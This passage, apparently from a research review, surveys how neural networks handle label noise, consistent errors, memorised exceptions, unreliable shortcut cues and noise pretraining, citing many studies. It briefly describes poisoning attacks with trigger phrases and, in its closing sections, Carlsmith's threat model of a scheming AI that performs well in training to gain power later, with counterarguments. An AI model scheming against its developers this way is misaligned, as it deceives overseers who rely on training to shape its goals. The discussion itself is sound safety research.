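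The correct answer kept its lead when the model couldn't predict the error but lost it when the selector was easy to learn. Selectors that used two or three digits gave shares of about 49% at 474 million weights. This pattern fits the bit count, since a model that learns the selector doesn't need extra bits to list which wrong answer goes with which problem.

However, the easy selector didn't make the models adopt the false answers. At 474 million weights, the correct answer still had about 65% of the probability split between it and the wrong answer the selector had picked. Combining the two shares gives a rough split of 43% for the correct answer, 24% for the selected wrong answer and 32% for other wrong answers, so the models had only partly learned the selector.

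Predictability alone can't explain the order either. One coherent rule is the most predictable error, but its share is 50%, higher than with the easy selector. Krestnikov scored the coherent rule against a single wrong answer, however, which makes the two shares less comparable. He also acknowledges that a share below 50% could mean that the models were less sure of the correct arithmetic, and that the random-error and easy-selector corpora did not contain the same problems.

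Krestnikov now describes compression as the motivation for his experiments rather than a mechanism they measured. He also withdraws the claims that the preference exists at every model size and that models actively favour coherent errors. It still holds that, in large enough models, unpredictable errors lose some probability to the correct answer, while a consistent false rule usually loses none.

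### Consistent errors in ordinary text

Krestnikov repeated the comparison on 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. For coherent errors, he gave each name its own fixed substitute throughout the corpus, so France always became Japan and Paris became Tokyo. For random errors, he drew a new substitute of the same type each time a name appeared. Half the training text was original and half was altered.

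With consistent substitutions, models preferred the true paragraph in only 46 to 49% of pairs. This figure is meaningful because each paragraph has just one false version. The rate of about 70% with random substitutions doesn't establish a preference for the true paragraph. A typical paragraph had eight names to replace and therefore a vast number of possible false versions, so a model that merely matched the frequencies would choose the true paragraph in nearly every pair.

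The aggregate share isn't a useful measure here either. Even paragraphs with a single name had about 2,800 possible substitutes, and the largest model trained only on unaltered text gave the correct name 5.6% of the total probability. The result that carries over to natural text is therefore that models don't reject a consistent substitution.

If a model doesn't reject a coherent falsehood, whether it prefers the true or the false version depends on how often each appears in the training data. In the unpaired mathematics corpus, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% of pairs when 80% were.

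Deliberate data poisoning also uses coherent errors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a few hundred planted documents could give models of very different sizes a hidden behaviour, however much clean text the training data contained. The behaviour depended on a trigger phrase, so the clean text probably contained little that contradicted it, whereas Krestnikov's false rules conflicted with correct answers to the same problems.

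### Rare examples that are worth memorising

In the two-part code, a true exception takes as many bits to describe as a mistake. One exception among 10,000 examples takes log₂ 10,000 bits for its position and log₂ 9 bits for its label, about 16.5 bits in all. Researchers studying image classifiers around 2020 ran into this problem when they tried to separate mislabelled images from unusual ones.

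Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, gave each training example a consistency score. They trained thousands of networks on random subsets containing 10 to 90% of the data, and measured how often networks that had not trained on an example predicted its recorded label. The score is the average of this rate over all subset sizes. A typical car scores high, because even a small training set contains many cars like it. An oddly shaped chair and a chair mislabeled "table" both score low.

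Networks also fitted high-scoring examples first. A simple measure of how early a network fits an example had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the score. When Jiang and colleagues randomised a quarter of the CIFAR-10 labels, the examples that networks learned most slowly included over 95% of the mislabelled ones. Learning speed varied more under SGD than under Adam, consistent with the idea that Adam weakens the advantage of strong patterns.

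A method that treats low-scoring examples as mislabeled will also flag rare, correct ones. Jiang and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring images from a dataset of house-number photos and retrained. Accuracy improved at first, because most of the removed images had wrong labels. It fell after about 10,000 removals, because they were then also discarding unusual but correct images. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer wrong labels, removing low-scoring images was no better than removing random ones.

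Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much a network gains by memorising such examples. They defined the memorisation of example i as

mem(i) = Pr(label correct | trained with i) − Pr(label correct | trained without i),

where "label correct" means that the network reproduces the recorded label. A typical image has a value near 0, since other images already teach the network its label. A wrong label and a one-of-a-kind correct example both have values near 1. Feldman and Zhang estimated the values for CIFAR-100 by training 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the images, which gave them about 1,200 networks that had never trained on any given image.

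On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The memorised images therefore contributed more to test accuracy than average ones, even though some had wrong labels.

In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs of images in which training on one memorised image made a network much more likely to classify one particular test image correctly. When they removed all the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall decline.

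Some of this benefit is an artefact of how people collected the data. The strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But over 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of those showed similar objects in images that did not come from the same series.

These results support a theory that Feldman proposed in 2019. In this theory, a large share of images belong to types so rare that the training set contains only one example of each. A network can classify other images of such a type only if it memorises that example. It can't distinguish in advance between an odd example of a rare type and a labelling mistake, so it has to memorise both to get the benefit. Whether this improves accuracy overall depends on how many of the odd examples are mistakes. Feldman and Zhang suggest that networks memorise so readily because people have tuned training methods on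 data that is mostly free of errors.

Methods that suppress memorisation, such as strong weight decay or dropout, can keep a network from fitting wrong labels, but they may also keep it from learning rare cases. Feldman and Zhang expect such methods to hurt accuracy most on groups with few training examples.

They also tested where memorisation happens by training one network on all the images, keeping its inner layers fixed, and retraining only the last layer on random subsets. Just 38 images then had a memorisation value above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The inner layers had already placed the unusual images close to others of their class.

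### Applying the rule too widely

Exceptions also affect the course of learning. Children learning English often say "went" at first, switch to "goed" after learning the regular past tense, and later return to "went". In 1986, Rumelhart and McClelland trained a neural network on English verbs, and it also over-applied the regular ending. Their work started a long debate about whether such mistakes require explicit rules in the mind.

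Later researchers planted exceptions in artificial languages, where they could control how common the exceptions were. In *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Hupkes and colleagues trained networks to follow written instructions for editing strings. For example, "echo remove_first A , B C" means dropping the first string and repeating the last letter of the second, which gives B C C. The team then changed the meaning of four combinations of instructions wherever they appeared. One was "echo remove_first", so the example above gave A B C instead.

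Exceptions made up only 0.1% of the uses of the less common instruction in each combination. During training, the networks often gave the answer that the general rule implies for these exceptions, although the training data contradicted it. At its peak, this happened on 88% of the exceptions for a Transformer, 79% for a convolutional network and 68% for an LSTM. The Transformer and the convolutional network then gradually learned the exceptions. The LSTM stopped applying the rule to them but often produced answers that matched neither the rule nor the training data.

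When exceptions made up 0.5% of uses, the networks hardly over-applied the rule. At 0.01%, the Transformer and the LSTM never learned the exceptions, and the convolutional network learned only some. This fits the two-part code, because the exceptions followed a rule of their own, and adding a second rule saves bits only when it covers enough cases. These results come from three runs per network without a search for the best settings, so they are weak evidence about which architecture handles exceptions best.

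Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, looked for the full sequence of early success, decline and recovery in a much simpler task. A small tanh network had to learn the curve sin(2πx) for x between 0 and 1, with the curve raised by 0.8 where x was between 0.55 and 0.70. He measured how far the network's output in that region lay above sin(2πx). An offset of 0 means the network applies the rule there, and 0.8 means it has learned the exception.

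The offset started at about 0.65, fell to 0.43 as the network learned the sine wave, and then rose towards 0.8. It fell most when exceptions were rare, by about 0.5 when they made up 2.5% of the training examples and by almost zero when they made up 40%. Two of three other curves gave the same sequence.

Sabatelli concludes that networks can partly learn an exception, lose it and recover it, but the early success may be a coincidence. The sine wave averages about −0.70 in the region where he measured the offset, so a network that outputs zero everywhere would have an offset of 0.70 without learning anything. The other curves fit this explanation, since an output of zero gives offsets of about 0.89 and 0.70 on the two that showed the decline and −0.48 on the one that did not. The experiment still shows a network applying the rule too widely before it learns the exception, as in the string-editing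 task. It doesn't establish that the network knew the exception beforehand, as the children did, which is why their mistakes are puzzling.

Real languages also have exceptions that share a pattern, such as "sing" and "sang", "ring" and "rang". *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) counts 157 irregular verbs of this kind among 3,958 Japanese verbs. Of these, 119 belong to one group, 37 to another, and one is in a group of its own. A network could learn the largest group as a smaller rule and apply it to new verbs, but it can only memorise the single verb. Testing on verbs absent from training is therefore a good way to measure rules, but it can't show whether a network can store a true exception.

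### When memorising is part of the task

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a network should learn both a rule and a set of facts. Each input is a random vector with one of two labels. A fixed linear rule determines the label with probability 1 − ε, and a coin flip determines it with probability ε. The paper calls a label set by coin flip a fact, like the name of a capital city, which no rule can predict.

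In the training data, facts are the same as label noise at a rate of ρ = ε/2, since half the coin flips agree with the rule. But when a network is tested on facts, it has to apply the rule to new inputs and also reproduce the coin-flip labels it was trained on. The modular addition networks that answered correctly even where their training labels were wrong would fail the second requirement, because they had forgotten the facts.

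Farné and colleagues analysed kernel methods, which correspond to very wide networks in which only the last layer is trained. Without regularisation, all the nonlinear kernels they studied could fit every label, facts included. But for many kernels, the amount of regularisation that gave the best accuracy on new inputs also reduced their recall of facts. Only some kernels achieved both the best possible generalisation and perfect recall with the same settings. Most work on label noise measures only accuracy on new inputs, which hides this difference.

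On a version of the task based on CIFAR-10, kernels with fixed features again showed a trade-off between recall and generalisation. Deeper networks that learned their own features came much closer to doing well at both.

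## Simple cues that are only partly reliable, and training on noise first

Photographs of waterbirds usually include water, which is much easier to recognise than the difference between a duck and a pheasant. A network that relies only on the water has learned a shortcut that fails when a photograph shows a duck on a lawn. Making such a cue less reliable tests how strongly training favours it.

### Bands, digits and trucks

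Shah and colleagues ran the best-known version of this test in 2020. Each input was a list of 50 numbers. A single threshold on the first number separated the two classes, while the classes occupied five alternating bands on each of the other 49. Any one of the 50 numbers was enough to predict every label. The team also built an image version by placing a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 picture, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck.

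To find out which cue a trained network used, they shuffled one cue among the test examples and left everything else unchanged. In the stacked images, for instance, each picture of a truck got the digit from another randomly chosen image. The network's accuracy drops to 50%, which is chance for two classes, if it relies on the digit alone, and stays the same if it ignores the digit.

The networks used only the simple cue. Shuffling it reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the banded cues together changed neither their answers nor their confidence. This was true of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and also with 249 banded cues beside the simple one. On the stacked images, four large convolutional networks relied entirely on the digits, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy given only the pictures.

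This makes a network fragile. A classifier that averaged all 50 cues would be hard to fool, because an attacker would have to change many of them at once. But Shah and colleagues found small changes that fooled the network on almost any input, with over 99% of the change in the simple cue. Averaging several independently trained networks didn't help much, because they all relied on that cue. Training on altered inputs designed to fool the network didn't help much either.

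The team also proved a theorem for networks with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple cue, one cue with three bands, and many inputs that are pure noise. After a fixed number of training steps, the network makes almost no errors, but its weights on the banded cue have barely moved from their random starting values. The weights on the simple cue are larger by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs.

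This may be because the three-band cue can have the same average value for both classes, since one class sits in the middle band and the other in the bands on either side. The left and right bands then push the early weights in opposite directions and largely cancel out. Only the simple cue pushes the weights in a consistent direction, and once the network has learned it, little loss remains to drive further learning.

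Morwani and colleagues extended the theorem to a much wider range of data, as long as the cues are independent within each class and only one of them can separate the classes with a single cut. An extremely wide network with one hidden layer then ends up depending on that cue alone. But their conditions also require this simple cue to separate the classes by at least twice the distance of any other cue. The simple cue is therefore also strong, and the bright-pixel experiments showed that strength can matter more than simplicity.

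### A simple cue that is wrong one time in twenty

Shah and colleagues then used the weakened simple cue, which had a tenth of its values scattered and could predict at most 95% of the labels correctly. They gave each of the other cues seven bands. The seven-band cues still predicted every label, and networks trained without the simple cue learned them perfectly.

After a search for the best learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, six fully connected networks scored between 94.0 and 94.9% on test data with the simple cue present. Shuffling that cue lowered all of their scores to about 50%, so they had learned nothing useful about the bands.

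The networks' training accuracy was between 98.4 and 99.9%, well above the 95% that the simple cue allows. They reduced the loss beyond what the cue could achieve, but they must have done so by memorising most of the examples it got wrong rather than by learning a better rule. Memorising these examples did not improve their test accuracy.

### When a better cue is worth its length

Shah and colleagues called this bias extreme, and for several years their result was the standard example of a network sticking with a bad cue. In March 2026, Marty and colleagues proposed a correction based on the two-part code, in which a longer rule pays off only with enough data. A learner that minimises the total number of bits should switch to the complex cue when the number of training examples exceeds

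N = (L_complex − L_simple) / (c_simple − c_complex),

where L is the length of a rule and c is the average number of bits per label that still have to be sent once the rule is known.

Suppose that the simple cue is right 95% of the time. The best a network can do with it is to give the indicated label a probability of 0.95. When the cue is right, the label costs −log₂ 0.95, or 0.074 bits, and when it is wrong, the label costs −log₂ 0.05, or 4.32 bits. The average is

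0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 0.286 bits per example.

A perfect cue saves the 0.286 bits per example needed to correct the unreliable cue's errors. If the perfect cue's rule is 2,000 bits longer, the savings make up for the extra length after 2,000/0.286, or about 7,000 examples. With fewer examples, the shortest description uses the unreliable cue. The threshold is very sensitive to reliability. It is about 2,500 examples for a simple cue that is right 75% of the time and about 25,000 for one that is right 99% of the time.

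It also matters whether the simple cue's failures are recognisable. In the data of Shah and colleagues, the scattered values all lie in a narrow strip around the boundary, where no other values occur. A network can therefore make confident predictions outside the strip and give both labels equal probability inside it. This wastes one bit on a tenth of the examples, or 0.1 bits per example on average, so offsetting the same 2,000 extra bits takes 20,000 examples.

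This weakens the control experiment, in which networks learned the bands once the simple cue was removed. Without that cue, the bands save a full bit per example, so a 2,000-bit rule makes up for its own length after 2,000 examples. When the cue is present, that takes 20,000 examples. A training set can therefore be large enough for networks to learn the bands when the cue is absent, but too small for switching from the cue to the bands to save bits overall. Training on different amounts of the same data would show whether this happened.

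### Testing the prediction

Marty and colleagues tested their formula on images of coloured digits, where the task was to say whether the digit was five or higher. In one group of images, low digits were green and high digits red, and in the other group the colours were reversed. The shape of the digit always predicted the label correctly, while colour alone predicted it 75% of the time if the first group made up 75% of the data.

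Some versions had a third cue, a column of 32 black or white pixels at the edge of the image. Each group had its own set of up to 100 such patterns. A network that memorised them all could identify an image's group, then work out the label from the group and the colour. The patterns are a complex cue that is useless outside the training data, because new images might have new patterns.

The team estimated the length of a rule from how fast networks learn it, because the length can't be read off a network's weights. They shuffled every cue but one, trained networks from scratch on larger and larger samples, and had each network predict the next batch of labels. The rule's length is the total loss on these predictions minus the loss a fully trained network would have had. For example, if the extra loss is half a bit per label over the first 1,000 examples and zero after that, the rule is 500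 bits long.

They used these lengths to predict the training set size at which the networks would switch. They then trained networks with all the cues present and used the shuffling test to find where the switch occurred. Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed sizes were close to equal, with a correlation of 0.976. Networks stopped relying on colour at smaller training set sizes when it was less reliable, and started using the pixel patterns at larger sizes when there were more patterns to memorise. The formula predicts a sudden switch, but the observed switch was gradual, with networks using both cues near the predicted size.

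In this account, more data doesn't always improve what a network learns. In one version of the experiment, the digits predicted only 85% of the labels, while the pixel patterns combined with colour predicted all of them. Networks relied on the digits most when the training set was of intermediate size. With more data they switched to the patterns, which made them more accurate on similar images but less reliable on others. Their preference for simple rules had kept them from using the patterns while the training set was small enough.

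The high correlation is better evidence for the formula than for the idea that networks compress data. The lengths come from learning curves, so the experiment shows that how fast networks learn each cue separately predicts how they choose between cues. An account that doesn't use bits might predict the same thing. The experiment was also limited to small MLPs trained with AdamW, and the team considered only rules that use separate sets of cues.

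Vashisht, Kumar and colleagues (2024) provide some independent evidence in *Impact of Label Noise on Learning Complex Features*. They trained small fully connected networks on stacked images. The top half was always a zero or a one that agreed with the label 95% of the time, while the bottom half predicted the label perfectly. The table shows test accuracy in percent after shuffling one half. A value near 50 means the network depended on that half.

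| Bottom half | Top digit shuffled | Bottom half shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 7 and 9 | 89.0 | 59.8 |
| Coats and dresses | 93.1 | 56.5 |
| Cars and trucks | 54.6 | 87.1 |

When the top digit was fully reliable, the networks relied on it whether the alternative was another pair of digits, two kinds of clothing, or cars and trucks. When it was only partly reliable, they mostly stopped using it if the alternative was digits or clothing. They kept using it if the alternative was cars and trucks, which are much harder for such small networks to tell apart. So whether networks keep relying on a weakened cue depends on how hard the better cue is to learn, as the formula implies.

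### Starting from a fit to random labels

The length of a rule in this sense depends on the learner, including its starting weights. Marty and colleagues suggest that this is one reason pretraining helps, since a network that has already learned something about birds needs fewer examples to learn to recognise ducks. Pretraining on noise should show whether bad starting weights can hinder learning, and whether simplicity bias returns once the noise is removed.

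Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, first trained networks on random labels. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some pixels in each copy and gave every copy its own random label. Once a network had fitted these labels, they then trained it with plain SGD on the original images with the correct labels.

An 18-layer ResNet reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 whether it started from random weights or from weights that had fitted random labels, but its test accuracy was 84.8% in the first case and 56.0% in the second. The drop in test accuracy was largest on CIFAR-100, at up to 40 percentage points, and it grew with the number of randomly labelled copies.

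In a small example, the team trained networks on two well-separated clusters of 50 points each, one for each class. A network that started from random weights drew a nearly straight boundary through the gap. A network that had first fitted random labels started with a very convoluted boundary and changed it only enough to classify every point correctly, so its final boundary was still convoluted and passed close to many of the points.

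In the plain ResNet runs, the second stage of training moved the weights by only about 20% of their final size, compared with 95% when training began from random weights. When the loss is close to zero, the gradient is too, so nothing pushes plain SGD towards a simpler function. The networks that learned modular addition also kept their memorised answers until weight decay removed them.

### What repairs a bad start

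Three common additions to SGD undo the damage: weight decay, data augmentation (here, shifted and mirrored images) and momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. The table gives the ResNet's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. Training accuracy was essentially 100% in every case.

| Added to plain SGD | From random weights | From a fit to random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8 | 56.0 |
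| Weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| Data augmentation | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| Momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7 | 94.2 |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| All three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that SGD's bias towards simple functions is too weak to overcome a bad starting point, and that regularisation matters far more than people had thought. They argue that regularisation penalises complicated functions even when they are far from fitting the data, which makes simple ones easier to find.

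The momentum row doesn't fit this explanation well, because momentum doesn't penalise complicated functions, yet on its own it closed nearly the whole gap. At the team's setting of 0.9, repeated steps in the same direction add up to a step ten times as long. Perhaps the network only needed larger steps to get away from where it started.

Weight decay may work partly in the same way. With all three additions, the weights moved 12.4 times their final size, so they must have started at no less than 11.4 times that size, and most of the movement was shrinkage. In layers followed by BatchNorm, shrinking the weights doesn't change what the network computes, but a step of the same length then changes their direction more. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2020) raised this issue and asked for a clarification or an experiment. The meta-reviewer also agreed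 with a reviewer that regularisation "can be" stronger than the built-in bias, whereas the paper had claimed that it is.

Data augmentation raised accuracy from 56.0% to 89.4% without a change in step size, so step size can't explain its effect. Augmentation may help because a memorised answer for one exact image often fails on a shifted copy, so the loss rises again and training continues.

These results limit what one can conclude from training on clean data. Plain SGD reaches good solutions from random weights, but this depends on the starting weights as well as on SGD. With all three additions, as in ordinary practice, bad starting weights made no measurable difference.

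### When random labels help

Other experiments found that pretraining on random labels can speed up later training. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that first fitted random labels on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images and then trained on 25,000 different ones. In many settings, they learned the second set faster than networks that started from random weights, whether the new labels were real or random.

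Fitting random labels makes a network's weights larger, and larger weights alone can speed up later training. The team therefore scaled the weights back to their original size before the second stage, and the advantage remained.

Their explanation is that a network can learn about the images even if the labels are meaningless. Small patches of a photograph vary much more in some directions than in others. For example, neighbouring pixels tend to get brighter or darker together. Random labels don't favour any direction, so any preferred directions that the first layer's weights develop during training must come from the images. The team proved this for Gaussian inputs and observed it in real images.

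They then tested whether these directions caused the faster learning. In a small convolutional network, they drew the first layer's weights at random but with the same preferred directions as in a network that had fitted random labels. This reproduced almost all of the advantage. In another test, they skipped the random labels and calculated the starting weights from the images alone. After 100 steps of training on real labels, a network with three layers initialised this way had a test accuracy of 40%, compared with 31% from ordinary random weights. After 1,000 steps, the difference had shrunk to three percentage points. The useful part of the pretraining therefore comes from the images and doesn't require memorising anything.

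In some settings, pretraining on random labels slowed later learning because many ReLU units in the later layers had become so specialised that they output zero for nearly all new images. A unit that outputs zero passes no gradient back, so it can't recover easily. Wider networks were less affected because they had enough other units that were still active. Whether pretraining helped or slowed later learning depended on details such as the size of the initial weights and the number of random classes.

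Here, "helps" means only that the network learns faster. In Maennel and colleagues' main example, final test accuracy on real labels was lower after random-label pretraining, whether the pretraining had sped up learning or slowed it down. They didn't investigate this drop, but it agrees with what Liu and colleagues found.

By contrast, a later paper, *Pretraining with Random Noise for Fast and Robust Learning without Weight Transport* (2024), reports that networks pretrained on random noise found simpler, lower-rank solutions and made fewer errors on new data. But these networks used feedback alignment, a method that sends error signals backwards through fixed random connections instead of through the network's own weights. Feedback alignment works well only once the weights have come to match those connections, and pretraining on noise helps them match. Networks trained with ordinary gradient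 descent have no such mismatch to correct. Guo and colleagues found that briefly pretraining language models on purely random tokens gave almost no benefit.

### Noise as a remedy for shortcuts

If a network tends to keep a complicated function once it has learned one, training it on noise first might get it to use more than the simplest cue. Vashisht and colleagues tried this with milder noise. They trained a network with 10% of the labels flipped, then trained it again on the correct labels. They report that this makes networks learn more complex and more varied features "without hurting performance".

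The evidence for the claim is strongest on data like the bands of Shah and colleagues, with one simple cue and three more complex ones. Shuffling the simple cue reduced average accuracy over ten runs to 50.3% after standard training and to 64.2% after pretraining with noise. Shuffling the second cue made no difference after standard training, but lowered accuracy from 100% to 91.6% after pretraining with noise, though the simple cue remained by far the most important. Without shuffling, all the networks classified every training and test example correctly, so using more cues did not reduce accuracy. Different sets of flipped labels also led to different final boundaries, whereas standard training produced nearly the same one each time.

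On the stacked images, pretraining with noise had a small effect or one in the wrong direction. When the top digit was fully reliable, it made networks use the clothing somewhat more (accuracy after shuffling the clothing fell from 98.3 to 88.6%), but it had almost no effect on the other two pairs. When the digit was only 95% reliable, networks given standard training already relied on the clothing. Pretraining with noise made them depend more on the unreliable digit, and accuracy after shuffling the digit fell from 93.1 to 81.2%. It did not increase the use of the pictures in networks that saw cars and trucks.

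The most realistic test used Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made in 2020 by pasting photographs of birds onto other backgrounds. In the training images, every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land. In the test set, the in-group has the same pairings and the out-group has the opposite ones.

| Test images | Standard training (%) | Noise first (%) |
|---|---|---|
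| In-group | 85.2 | 78.1 |
| Out-group | 38.5 | 44.1 |

Out-group accuracy rose by 5.6 points, but in-group accuracy fell by 7.1. In-group images resemble the training set, as test data normally do, so performance on typical test data suffered. Average accuracy over the two equally sized groups fell from 61.9% to 61.1%.

The rise on the out-group isn't clear evidence that the networks learned more about birds either. A network that relies on a misleading background does worse than guessing, so making its answers more random would raise its out-group accuracy. Suppose pretraining with noise had merely replaced some answers with guesses, enough to lower in-group accuracy from 85.2% to 78.1%. If the guesses were coin flips, out-group accuracy would rise to about 41%. If 77% of the guesses were "landbird", matching the share of landbirds in the training data, it would rise to about 48%. The measured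 44.1% lies between these estimates. Landbirds also make up 78% of each test group, so always answering "landbird" would score about as well as these networks on the in-group and far better on the out-group.

Vashisht and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which trains a network towards a mixture of the recorded label and an even split between the classes. Standard training with label smoothing gave an out-group accuracy of 43.5%, though with a lot of variation between runs, and an in-group accuracy of 84.4%. Out-group accuracy rose nearly as much as with noisy pretraining, while in-group accuracy fell by less than one point.

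## What the bias's survival would imply for theories of training

Simplicity bias could come from a prior built into the architecture, from the order in which gradient descent learns, or from a trade-off in description length. All three could contribute in a real network, but each alone leads to a different prediction about training on corrupted data.

| Question | Prior in the architecture | Learning order | Description length |
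|---|---|---|---|
| Which examples does the network fit first? | No prediction without a further assumption | Those whose gradients agree, usually the correctly labelled ones | No prediction about time, only about which rule wins with a given amount of data |
| Does the rule remain after the network has memorised the errors? | Yes, if the rule with exceptions is more probable than other functions that fit | Yes, if later learning adds to the early function without overwriting it | Yes, if the rule saves more bits than it takes to write down |
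| Does changing the optimiser matter? | Hardly | Yes | Only if it changes how many bits a rule takes |
| Does the bias return after training on noise? | Yes, whatever the starting weights | Only if something moves the weights far from where the noise left them | Yes, unless the noise has made the simple rule longer for this network |

The prior describes finished networks, so by itself it doesn't imply any order of learning. Deriving an order requires a further assumption, such as that a half-trained network resembles a random network that fits only some of the labels.

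The prior and description length overlap more than they appear to in the table. Any prior can serve as a code in which a function with probability P(f) takes −log₂ P(f) bits, so a function that one random network in a million computes takes about 20 bits. The most probable function that fits the data is then also the one with the shortest description. This equivalence may not hold for other measures of length. Marty and colleagues measured length by how many examples networks need to learn a rule, a number that can depend on the optimiser as well as the architecture.

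### Observations that separate the accounts

High accuracy on clean test data despite random wrong labels in training is compatible with all three accounts, since the rule is more probable than a patchwork of individual answers, its gradients add up, and it is shorter. All three also allow a consistent false rule to do more harm than scattered errors, so neither result favors one account over the others.

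Changing the optimiser while keeping the architecture fixed is more informative. Suppose networks trained with SGD and with Muon both fit every label, including the wrong ones, but only the SGD networks follow the rule on new inputs. The prior would be the same for both, so it couldn't explain the difference.

Starting weights provide another test of whether training draws functions in proportion to their prior. If it did, a network that had first fitted random labels would end up with the same kind of function as any other network. With plain SGD it didn't, although adding momentum alone nearly removed the difference. Someone who favours the prior can answer that plain SGD got stuck, but then the explanation again depends on the path of training.

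The learning-order account would be hard to defend if networks learned in a different order but reached the same outcome. Liu and Lu's modular addition networks come close to this, since they fitted wrong labels slightly before correct ones and still learned the rule. Because the lead was small, a larger reversal would be a better test.

The description-length account can predict how much data a network needs before it is worth learning the rule. With ten classes and symmetric noise, knowing the rule saves

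log₂ 10 − H(ρ) − ρ log₂ 9

bits per label, where H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) is the cost of saying whether a label is wrong. A rule of 1,000 bits makes up for its length after about 300 examples without noise, 510 at ρ = 20%, 1,360 at 50% and 15,600 at 80%. The number of training steps doesn't appear in the formula. If the amount of data at which networks pick up the rule followed these numbers, that would favour description length, whereas a switch that depended mainly on the number of steps would favour learning order.

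### Trained and random networks on the same errors

The most direct way to separate the effect of the prior from that of the training path is to compare networks trained by gradient descent with random networks that fit the same corrupted data. Pakman and colleagues made this comparison on clean labels to test the volume hypothesis. A corrupted version would use the same images, replace 20 or 40% of the labels at random, and keep those labels fixed. The experimenter would train one set of networks until they fit every label, sample another set at random from all the weight settings that fit every label, and compare the two sets' clean test accuracy.

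Gradient training was already 5 to 14 points ahead of random networks with 600 clean images, so the comparison should measure how this baseline gap changes with ρ. If the gap stays about the same, the path of training doesn't especially protect the rule against errors. If random networks lose the rule much faster than trained ones, the path does protect it. If the gap closes because the trained networks fall to the level of the random ones, the path's advantage depends on clean labels.

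A follow-up would need more varied optimisers than the original study. Pakman and colleagues trained all their gradient-based networks with Adam, including those they call gradient descent, and Adam may weaken the advantage of strong patterns. Training some networks without Adam's rescaling, and others with Muon, would show whether the gap depends on learning order.

Computing time is the main obstacle, since the sampler took weeks even though it covered only networks that missed at most five training labels. That range would suit a smaller experiment with 600 images and exactly five wrong labels, because it would include networks that follow the rule and miss only those five. If the misses fell at random, a network with five misses would miss exactly the wrong labels about once in 640 billion cases. A much higher rate would mean that the prior favours the rule even over functions that fit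 the training labels better.

Pakman and colleagues cite a proof by Harel and colleagues (2024) that typical networks show "tempered overfitting", meaning that they fit noisy labels and lose some accuracy but still perform well above chance. Such a proof shows that random networks can keep part of the rule, but it does not establish whether trained networks keep more.

### Counting the goals a model could have

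Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, also reason from simplicity bias about which of many possible goals training will produce. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines the worst case, a model that performs well in training to gain power later. Such a schemer must understand that it is in training, care about what happens after the period over which training rewards it, and conclude that high reward now will serve that later aim.

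The counting argument for expecting schemers compares how many goals would produce good behaviour with and without scheming. Carlsmith's example is a model rewarded for collecting gold coins. A non-schemer does well only if it wants something quite specific, such as the coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training would help it achieve that goal. So more possible schemers than non-schemers would get high reward, and, other things equal, training should produce a schemer.

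Carlsmith doubts the strict version of the counting argument, which treats every such model as equally likely. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every non-schemer-like goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of candidates, 100 extra steps would offset that ratio, and he understands that a large training run may have more than a million steps. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which the many routes to scheming make it worth taking seriously until someone finds a strong reason why training would avoid it. He calls this version unprincipled and informal, but concludes that a fairly large part of the case for expecting schemers rests on some form of counting.

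A separate argument is that if training favours simple goals, schemers have an advantage because they can have whichever goal is simplest. Carlsmith estimates that this advantage is tiny. A model that knows 2⁵⁰ concepts needs at most 50 bits on average to point to one of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer with the simplest possible goal saves about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Scheming may also require extra reasoning, which could take up more parameters than the simpler goal saves. If simplicity did decide the matter, a model trained on gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen because that goal was shorter, which is the kind of prediction Carlsmith is sceptical of.

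### Whether counting predicts that networks never generalise

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that counting arguments would also predict that networks never generalise. Far more functions overfit the training data than generalise from it, because a function that overfits can give almost any output on new inputs, while one that generalises must give specific outputs. By this reasoning, training should find a function that overfits.

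Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10 to the power of 430,096,561 functions fit all the training data. Almost none of these functions get even half of the remaining problems right, yet networks trained on the task generalise. Networks can also represent bad solutions, so a limit on what they can represent doesn't explain this. Belrose and Pope describe work by Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to fit the training data but fail on new examples. The failing networks had weights close to those that SGD normally finds.

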